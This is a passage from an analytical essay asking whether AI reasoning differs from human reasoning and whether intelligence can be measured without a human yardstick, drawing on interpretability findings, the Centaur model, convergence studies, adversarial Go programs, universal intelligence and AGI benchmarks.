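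People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. So the model is not inhuman just because its explanation doesn't match its process. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people are bad at explaining snap judgements but much better at reporting a procedure they carried out step by step. Someone who says she carried the 1 when adding nearly always did.

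Parts of the model's method also resemble how people add. Many people know the sums of single digits by heart, and a shopper may estimate a bill before working it out. The model uses this method even when no sum is written out. Lindsey and colleagues found the same last-digit feature active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

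In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already found stranger arithmetic in a much smaller network. They studied modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Without being taught trigonometry, the network had learned to treat each number as a turn around a circle. It combined two turns using trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and read the answer from where the combined turn ended. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a related method in three mid-sized language models, which represent numbers on a shape like a spiral staircase. Roughly, the height on the staircase corresponds to the size of a number and the position around it to properties such as the last digit.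 This fits fairly well with what the Anthropic researchers found, although the trigonometric account does not cover some of their features.

On other tasks the process looks more like ours. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas become active first and help produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, candidate words for the end of a line were active before the model began the line. These are selected successes, however. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations cover a small part of what the model does.

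### A model trained to predict human choices

Some psychologists think the likeness is easier to see at a more general level than the steps of a sum. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) reviewed 363 articles and argued that people and AI systems work by comparable mechanisms, because both rely more on statistical processing, association and approximation than on perfect logic. They are right that critics of AI often compare it with an idealised human who never guesses. But they set out to support the case that people and AI are "very much alike", and "statistical processing" is broad enough to describe a program that forecasts the weather from past measurements, which few people would call human-like.

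Predicting what people will do is a harder test. Binz, Akata and colleagues built a model called Centaur to do this, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected the results of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices, and rewrote them as text. The experiments included gambling on slot machines, remembering letters and learning which cards predict rain. They then further trained Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict each choice. This increased the number of adjustable values in the model by only 0.15 per cent.

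In the main test, the researchers used data from a tenth of the participants in each experiment, which they had kept out of the training. On a logarithmic score where lower is better, Centaur averaged 0.44, against 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the specific tasks. Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third slot machine to a game that had two, or tested logical reasoning, which they had excluded from the training.

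This is good evidence that Centaur performs like a human, at least where experiments can be put into words, but it doesn't show that Centaur's underlying process is human-like. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data that had some statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted human strategies in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy and those of an artificial agent with only 35 per cent. But they had trained it on people, so its lower accuracy with the agent doesn't tell us whether it could have learned the agent's behaviour just as well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that Centaur's proponents assume that similar behaviour is enough for similar cognition, which is the point in dispute. Some of Centaur's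 behaviour also differs from that of humans. Critics in a report by Science (2025) pointed out that it can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. People's errors in remembering digits are among psychologists' best clues to how memory works, so a model that doesn't make them probably remembers in some other way.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) objected in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swap without warning halfway through the game. A program that always predicts the player's previous choice will be right on most turns, because people mostly repeat themselves. But if the program played the game itself, it would never switch machines.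 When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama was worse at predicting choices but adapted more naturally.

The two teams also disagree about a game in which players have either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have more choices ahead. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine as the game went on, and did not find the human pattern. Both results could be correct, because two players can play differently and finish with the same score.

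Another criticism, made by Liu and Ding (2025) in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, is that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand the instructions it is given. They removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time, and Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the psychologists' models did. Its success without the instructions is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a person who saw the choices and the payoffs could often work out what the game was. Stronger evidence is that Centaur still beat those models on two of the four tasks when it saw only the sequence of keys that a participant had pressed. It must have been using habits in the key-pressing, such as repetition or alternation. But its predictions got worse whenever the researchers removed information, so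 it was making some use of the instructions.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Centaur can be useful despite these problems. The researchers had AI agents invent theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to tell the theories apart, and run them on Centaur instead of people. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with human participants. The average squared errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two textbook theories used as starting points. Theories the same system had developed using those human experiments did only slightly better, at 0.018. One of the lead researchers had worked on Centaur and the other on the critique by Namazova and colleagues, and they agree that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places. They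 argue that a simulator needs to be right only about the differences between rival theories. Their task also avoided Centaur's known weaknesses, because participants got no feedback and each choice was independent of the last.

### Brains, networks and convergence

Binz and colleagues also tested whether the numbers inside Centaur could predict human brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people, each of whom had made 300 choices in a game. Centaur's numbers predicted the activity in each region better than the original Llama's, although its training had included no brain data. Both did much better than a conventional psychological model. With a different set of scans, from five people reading sentences, Centaur's extra training made very little difference. The improvement was barely significant when they pooled all the model's layers, and not significant in any single layer.

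A prediction of this kind shows that the network contains information related to what the brain is doing, but not that the two use that information in the same way. Some of the similarity might also come from the network's design rather than from what it has learned, so Binz and colleagues ran a comparison with a network whose weights were random. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result that supports such precautions. On a common measure of similarity between language models, untrained networks scored 0.864 with one another, while trained ones scored only 0.612.

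The same difficulty affects the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as AI models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They claimed that this happens even between models that learn from pictures and models that learn from text. If they are right, human brains might be converging on the same model, and machines would resemble us more as they improved.

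*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Larger models use longer lists of numbers to represent each item, and some measures give higher scores for longer lists even when the lists are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances of a good match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture went with the wrong text, measured the similarity again, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

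They applied this to 204 pairs of models, each consisting of one language model and one vision model, using 1,024 pictures with matching text. The result depended on what they compared:

- For the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the steady rise with size disappeared.
- For each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Unrelated models would share only about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023).

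Two models might therefore both place a violin close to a cello and a trumpet close to a trombone, but differ on how far the strings are from the brass. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, that the correction for picking the best layer may itself have removed the overall trend, in which case the stronger claim remains open.

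Even if the stronger claim were true, it would be little evidence about how the models reason. *Convergence Without Understanding*, which covers models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion adjustable values, found that similarity was concentrated in the early processing of the input, before the models reach a decision, and was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Two people can likewise read a chess position the same way and choose different moves. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related point about the name "Platonic", which is that converging models may only have found the same statistical patterns in their data. Inferring a single reality behind those patterns requires a further argument.

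Even if human and machine representations converged, that would not make human thinking the standard. Suppose people and machines both came to represent violins as similar to cellos because the two instruments really are similar. People and machines would then agree because both had represented the world accurately. Any other successful thinker would agree with them too, so human thinking would be just one example of thinking that fits the world well.

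### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

It is easier to show that AI systems and humans perform differently than to show that they reason differently. The board game Go provides an unusually clear example of a difference in performance. The program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

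The attacking program won through a trick rather than skill at Go. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo played as though the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 out of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo program without help from a computer. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

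Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the trick in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They added positions from the attack to the program's training, ran repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each learned to beat the other, and replaced the kind of network that KataGo uses with a different kind. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, which won most of their games and in one case about 91 per cent. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

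Human experts have blind spots too, but a professional Go player who had lost to the ring once would presumably look out for rings from then on, including rings of slightly different shapes. The programs improved against the examples they had seen but seem not to have learned the general pattern. This difference in how people and programs learn is surprising because the programs play so much better than any person.

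One weakness of current frontier models is their unreliability on elementary tasks, which Kelly and colleagues measured and which is part of what makes these models unlike us. We expect a person who can do research mathematics to reliably count the coffee mugs without steam. In a machine, the ability to do research mathematics is not good evidence of the ability to count reliably, which is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such intelligence strange.

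How much these failures reveal about reasoning depends on their cause. Most of the wrong answers in that exam involved visual perception. If a model misreads a picture but reasons correctly from the misreading, the error is more a failure of perception than of reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf's warning about incidental causes of failure applies here. The Go programs are a better test of reasoning because they receive the exact position of every stone and still misjudge the ring.

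### Whether the difference is one of kind

A pocket calculator does long division faster than a person, but a patient person with paper could get the same answers, so the difference is one of degree. A difference in kind requires a stricter test, and a reasonable one is whether people could follow the machine's method if someone explained it and gave them enough time. Nagel's species of permanent nine-year-olds would fail this test with general relativity, even with a patient teacher.

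By this test, none of the reasoning described here comes close to differing in kind from human reasoning. Anyone who has read this far can add 36 and 59 the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Adding by rotation would be very tedious to do in one's head, but it uses school trigonometry. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude in November 2026 is a harder case because of its length, but a computer has checked it step by step, and a person could in principle check any single step.

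An odd pattern of abilities is a reason to test a system carefully before relying on it, but it doesn't by itself amount to another kind of thinking. A looser test, which counts a mind as different in kind if its pattern of successes and failures lies outside the usual human range, would already include KataGo, but it would also include some people. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, got steadily better at tracing shapes in a mirror while believing each time that he had never tried it before. Very few people improve at a skill without remembering that they have practised it, yet we describe him as a man with an unusual injury, without supposing that he had a different kind of intelligence.

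The evidence on process is also biased towards familiar methods. Researchers can describe a model's method only when they understand it, which Lindsey and colleagues did for about a quarter of their prompts. If a model used a method that people could not follow even in principle, it would be among the other three-quarters, where it would look the same as a method that is merely complicated. So the evidence does not show that AI reasoning differs from ours in kind, but it can't rule this out.

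Anyone who argues that machines are not intelligent because their processes differ from ours needs to say which differences matter and how large they must be. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first identifies Texas and then Austin, much as a person might, but it adds 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach. It would be odd to conclude that the model is intelligent about state capitals but not about addition.

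## Whether intelligence can be measured without a human yardstick

If a system's methods don't settle whether it is intelligent, researchers can instead measure how well it performs tasks. But they have to choose the tasks, and most tests use ones that people do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid relying on human tasks. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns the definition into a formula that doesn't mention people. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls this measure "non-anthropocentric".

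### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, after which the agent acts again. Almost any game or problem fits this description. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observations and the winnings are the rewards. The best policy is always to guess one head if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice if they are biased and change her guess.

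An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, understood as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
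- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

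There are infinitely many environments, so their weights can't all be equal and still add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. One reason to doubt it is that an environment with a short description may be one that nobody is likely to face or cares about.

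Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, would have very low universal intelligence because it does extremely well in one environment, which has a small weight, and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. That ranking seems right if the aim is to measure generality.

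### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the only environments are a coin game, a maze and a card game. Agent A gets the full reward in the coin game and nothing in the other two, and agent B gets nothing in the coin game and the full reward in the other two. One programming language has a built-in command for tossing coins, so the coin game takes 1 bit to describe, the maze 2 and the card game 3. Another language has built-in commands for maps and cards, so the coin game takes 3 bits, the maze 1 and the card game 2.

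| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Weight in the first language | Weight in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Maze | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Card game | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 0.375 in the first language, so A is more intelligent. In the second language, B is more intelligent, scoring 0.75 to A's 0.125, though neither agent has changed.

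A few extra bits in an environment's description can reverse a ranking, as they did for A and B, because each one halves the environment's weight in the formula. Legg and Hutter knew that complexity depends on the language, but thought it hardly mattered. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator added, so switching languages lengthens any description by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits make little difference to a description a billion bits long, but the environments that count most have the shortest descriptions.

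Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can almost entirely determine an agent's score. In one of their environments, an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", where it never gets any. They choose a language that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. An agent that happens to begin with the right action then scores above 0.999, and any other scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as one likes to the maximum under some language. Hutter had earlier designed AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score. But AIXI can score close to the minimum if it is built around one language and scored using another.

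Excluding such languages as unnatural would require a test of which languages are natural. Leike and Hutter agree that these languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test. Requiring a short translation to and from some ordinary reference language doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the reference language. The heaven-and-hell weights also don't require a long translation. They leave a thousandth of the total weight for the ordinary environments, which is like adding only ten bits to every ordinary description, since 2^(−10) is about a thousandth.

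Dropping the weights does not solve the problem. Suppose one agent counts as more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent would then rank above any other. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that rewards either one forever after their actions first differ and gives the other nothing. So any ranking of agents over all possible environments depends on someone's decision about how much each environment counts.

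The formula therefore defines intelligence without referring to people, but measuring it still depends on human choices. A person would choose the language, and would probably choose one in which familiar situations are easy to describe. No program can calculate K for every environment, so a practical test could only approximate the measure. These limits don't show that the yardstick has to be human, since another species, such as dolphins, could design a test that weights environments by what matters to them.

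### The case for a human yardstick

AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a measure of intelligence should be openly based on human tasks. It first distinguishes intelligence from skill, because developers can produce skill at any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI Five, for example, practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but within days of its public release less accomplished players found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

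Chollet thinks there is no neutral range of tasks. By the No Free Lunch theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can be good at some problems only by being bad at others. People, too, are good at some problems and bad at others. They are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when psychologists ask for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest remaining point. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares general intelligence with physical fitness, since a fit person can run, swim and climb but would die at once on the surface of Venus.

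On this view, researchers have to state the range of tasks a measure covers, and Chollet thinks human tasks are the only range they can assess meaningfully at present. He writes that an anthropocentric frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". But he says that intelligences very different from ours could exist and have value, and he sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit. So he accepts the yardstick claim but neither of the stronger claims about human thinking.

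A fair comparison also requires similar starting knowledge. Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which holds that people are born with four kinds of knowledge. They expect objects to hold together and not to vanish, they expect some things to be agents that pursue goals, and they have a basic sense of small numbers and of simple geometry, such as distance and inside or outside. Chollet wants a test to assume this knowledge and nothing more. A question about cats would favour anyone who already knew the concept. A machine without a concept of objects would be at a disadvantage, and one whose developers had built in solutions to the puzzles would have an unfair advantage. He notes that other primates share most of this knowledge, so his standard is less specific to humans than it may seem.

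Chollet is right that a measure needs a range of tasks, but he sometimes fails to distinguish tasks that matter to people from tasks that people can do. Physicists care a great deal about improving LIGO, yet none of them had found the design that the program found. When we measure how good a system is at such work, we choose the task based on human interests, but human performance may be a poor reference.

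His own test, ARC, consists of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples. People find them easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the best 2025 competition entry scored 24 per cent on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 84.6 per cent under different conditions, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The third version puts systems into unfamiliar environments that require many steps. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Newer models have since replaced both systems.

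A system that had become efficient at learning in general would presumably have done better on the third version. The results fit a concern raised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that such tests may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle. The percentages also leave out much of what Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on his tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

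### Whether human intelligence is general

If Chollet is right about how specialised people are, "general intelligence" is a misleading name for what they have. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about this on social media in December 2025. LeCun had said that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that people seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer could compute, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people evolved to hunt and gather, yet went on to invent chess and build airliners.

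LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words. He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He also calculated that a brain can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, and a visual task consists of answering yes or no to each possible pattern, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such tasks. A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, can be wired in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways.

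LeCun's calculation is sound, but it shows only that nothing physical is universal, which Hassabis had already accepted, and not that people are narrow compared with other possible thinkers. Almost all of those tasks have no pattern in them, so the only way to perform one would be to store a separate answer for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. No machine that anyone could build would perform noticeably more of them than a brain can. Chollet's example of the longest route is better evidence that people are narrow, since a very simple rule does better than they do.

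Human ability can be a useful yardstick whether or not LeCun is right that humans are specialised animals. The length of a king's foot was an arbitrary unit, but builders could use it to compare planks. Similarly, an employer may want to know whether a machine matches human ability.

### A score based on human abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a detailed human yardstick in *A Definition of AGI*. They used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results. It gave them ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. They tested two of OpenAI's models:

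| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. The project's website lists scores only for these two models, so we can't yet use the measure to place the much stronger systems of late 2026.

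The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 overall and still have something like amnesia. They also point out that developers hide such weaknesses by working around them, for instance by letting a model refer back to a huge amount of text instead of learning from it.

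Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that is 90 per cent proficient in processing speed earns nine points for it even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next, and he doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten abilities at all. If the ten scores were multiplied instead of added, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get a total of zero, because both score zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings would be reasonable. Leike and Hutter found much the same difficulty in the universal measure, except that here the weights are explicit.

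A test designed for people also includes things that matter mainly to people. Both models scored only 3 out of 10 for speed, although they can write faster than any human. They earned one point each for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and none for the other seven items, which include reaction times and using a mouse to draw circles. Chollet had already warned that psychologists' lists of abilities were perhaps too anthropocentric to serve as a strict template for machines. He also wanted to leave out acquired abilities such as reading and writing, because an efficient learner could pick them up.

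The human standard is also demanding. A full score requires mastering everything on the list, which is more than a university degree requires. Many people would score below 100 points even though Hendrycks and colleagues consider them generally intelligent, and it is not obvious why a machine should have to do better.

### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a line that runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They say its human standard is shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled.

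The human yardstick shifts because people tend to change the requirements once a machine has met them. Many people regarded chess as a high point of human intellect until computers mastered it. A more recent dispute over requirements came in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus, who had helped write Hendrycks's definition of AGI, for then turning to a more demanding list of requirements from a bet.

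But some shifts are reasonable. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell thought that playing chess involved planning, perception and several kinds of learning. As Chollet points out, it does in humans, but Deep Blue played without most of them. That gave researchers a good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. The shift would not have been reasonable if their only reason had been that a machine had won.

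The standard is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a model that divides all thinking into types of task, weights each type and assigns some system an intelligence score of 3.56. They argue that someone could always produce an equally plausible model with a very different result. This is a good objection to precise scores, but it is weaker against rough comparisons, and they themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

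Their third complaint is that nothing singles out human beings as the standard. Apes can't spell, but they presumably have general intelligence too. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a test could be designed around dolphins' abilities that every human would fail. A defender of the human yardstick can reply that we often have a good reason to compare machines with people. For example, a firm that may replace its bookkeeper with a program needs to know whether the program does the job as well. But this only justifies comparing them at bookkeeping, and doesn't show that human abilities define general intelligence.

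All three complaints rest on the view that general intelligence may not be a single thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it as covering a vast number of goals and environments. A system can be good with some and bad with others, so intelligence varies along a vast number of dimensions. For instance, recognising objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of processing, but it isn't clear that it belongs on the same scale as solving verbal puzzles. No set of weights for combining the dimensions is correct.

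### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking instead how familiar an intelligence is. *Familiar intelligence* resembles ours in performance or in process. Familiarity depends on who "we" are, since a student in an American university may find her neighbour's way of thinking more familiar than a hunter-gatherer's. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses are, and AI is stranger than either because it doesn't share the bodies and needs that all animals have. An intelligence can be strange without being lower or higher than ours. The advantage of these terms is that they openly describe a relation to us, while "human-level" can sound like a point on a natural scale.

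The distinction matters most when people judge AI by its mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This finding counts against the view of some critics that such mistakes show the program never grasped the concept. People also make absurd mistakes when they look at optical illusions, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

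We can infer a lot about a person from one mistake because human abilities are usually correlated. In a strange intelligence they may not be, as with the models that do research mathematics but miscount coffee mugs. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre failure is not evidence that an AI system lacks general intelligence. The same reasoning limits what people can infer from a success. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but a score is only a sign of wider abilities in people, and it may not be one in a machine.

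This seems right about isolated errors, but not about every failure. When superhuman Go programs kept losing to new variations on one trick, that was good evidence that they had a general weakness in judging surrounded groups. Strange systems are also harder to check. An employer knows roughly where a tired bookkeeper will slip up, but nobody knows in advance where to look for a strange system's errors.

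### Whether abilities go together in machines

A defender of a single scale can answer that abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists can summarise each person's results in one number, a weighted total of their scores, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the differences between people on these tests. If the same holds for AI, a rough ranking could be useful even though no choice of weights is exactly right.

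The pattern does hold for language models, and more strongly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the published scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single number accounted for 90 per cent of the differences among these models' scores. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, but the figure was still 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the trend over time. He also cites a study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found 66 per cent.

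The pattern may be getting weaker. On four of the benchmarks, one number accounted for 92 per cent of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later group contained just four models, so Krakauer treats the change as suggestive. After subtracting the general factor, he also found that models unusually good at competition mathematics for their overall level tended to be good at advanced science and relatively weak at school arithmetic.

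The correlations also do not show that models have a single underlying capacity. As Krakauer notes, most models learn from much the same text, and companies deliberately improve them on the same well-known benchmarks. Those facts alone could make the scores rise together.

Even a strong correlation among language models' benchmark scores wouldn't put people and machines on one scale. Height roughly predicts weight among adults, but it doesn't help compare the weight of a person with that of a stepladder. Similarly, a model with a higher general score will probably beat another model at most benchmark tasks, so a company choosing between the two can sensibly start with that score. But the company can't use it to infer how either model compares with a person at tasks outside the benchmarks.

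### The dispute over human-level AI

Chen and colleagues used a human yardstick when they argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has general intelligence. They started by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then refined this definition by considering examples, from Einstein to imaginary aliens and oracles. They assumed that people have general intelligence. Since no individual has mastered every field, they didn't require a machine to match both number theorists in number theory and physicists in physics.

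Whether a model can do "almost all" tasks depends on how the tasks are counted. If counting objects in a picture is one task among thousands, a model that does it unreliably can still do almost all of them, but the failure seems much larger if each everyday occasion for noticing how many things are present is a separate task. There is no correct way to count tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise this objection to any single scale.

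In the Leiter Reports discussion of the comment, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), one participant objected that a big enough look-up table could do every task without being intelligent, much as Block had argued. He added that we rightly judge people and machines by different evidence. A glance is enough to identify a fruit in a grocer's shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Likewise, he argued, we know that engineers built chatbots to produce human-sounding text, so their conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence than a person's. He thought that a silicon alien would deserve more credit if it had evolved.

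This is a fair point about evidence from conversation, but researchers can also look inside a model. When Anthropic's team examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that it computed a sum in stages, and they found nothing like a stored reply for every question. The fruit argument is a reason to look for more evidence of this kind, which could support the case for machine intelligence.

Another reader thought the comparison was unfair to people, because AI systems use far more data, memory and energy than anyone has. He said Chen and his co-authors were like someone who fires a projectile from a huge cannon, compares its path with a bird's and announces that we have achieved flight. He wanted to compare a machine with a human who uses the same energy and space. Like Chollet, he was asking how efficiently a system gets its results. Efficiency is worth measuring, but a hospital will care mostly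 about whether a machine's diagnoses are correct.

A third contributor asked what "an LLM" (a large language model) refers to. The term could mean GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5, or all the computation that a company runs. He concluded that there may be no definite thing that could be intelligent. That seems too strong, since we can measure a factory's output without deciding whether the factory is one thing or many. But the question matters to anyone who reports a score. The same model may do much better with a search engine and a notebook than without them, as a person does, and two testers who disagree about its intelligence may have tested it with different tools.

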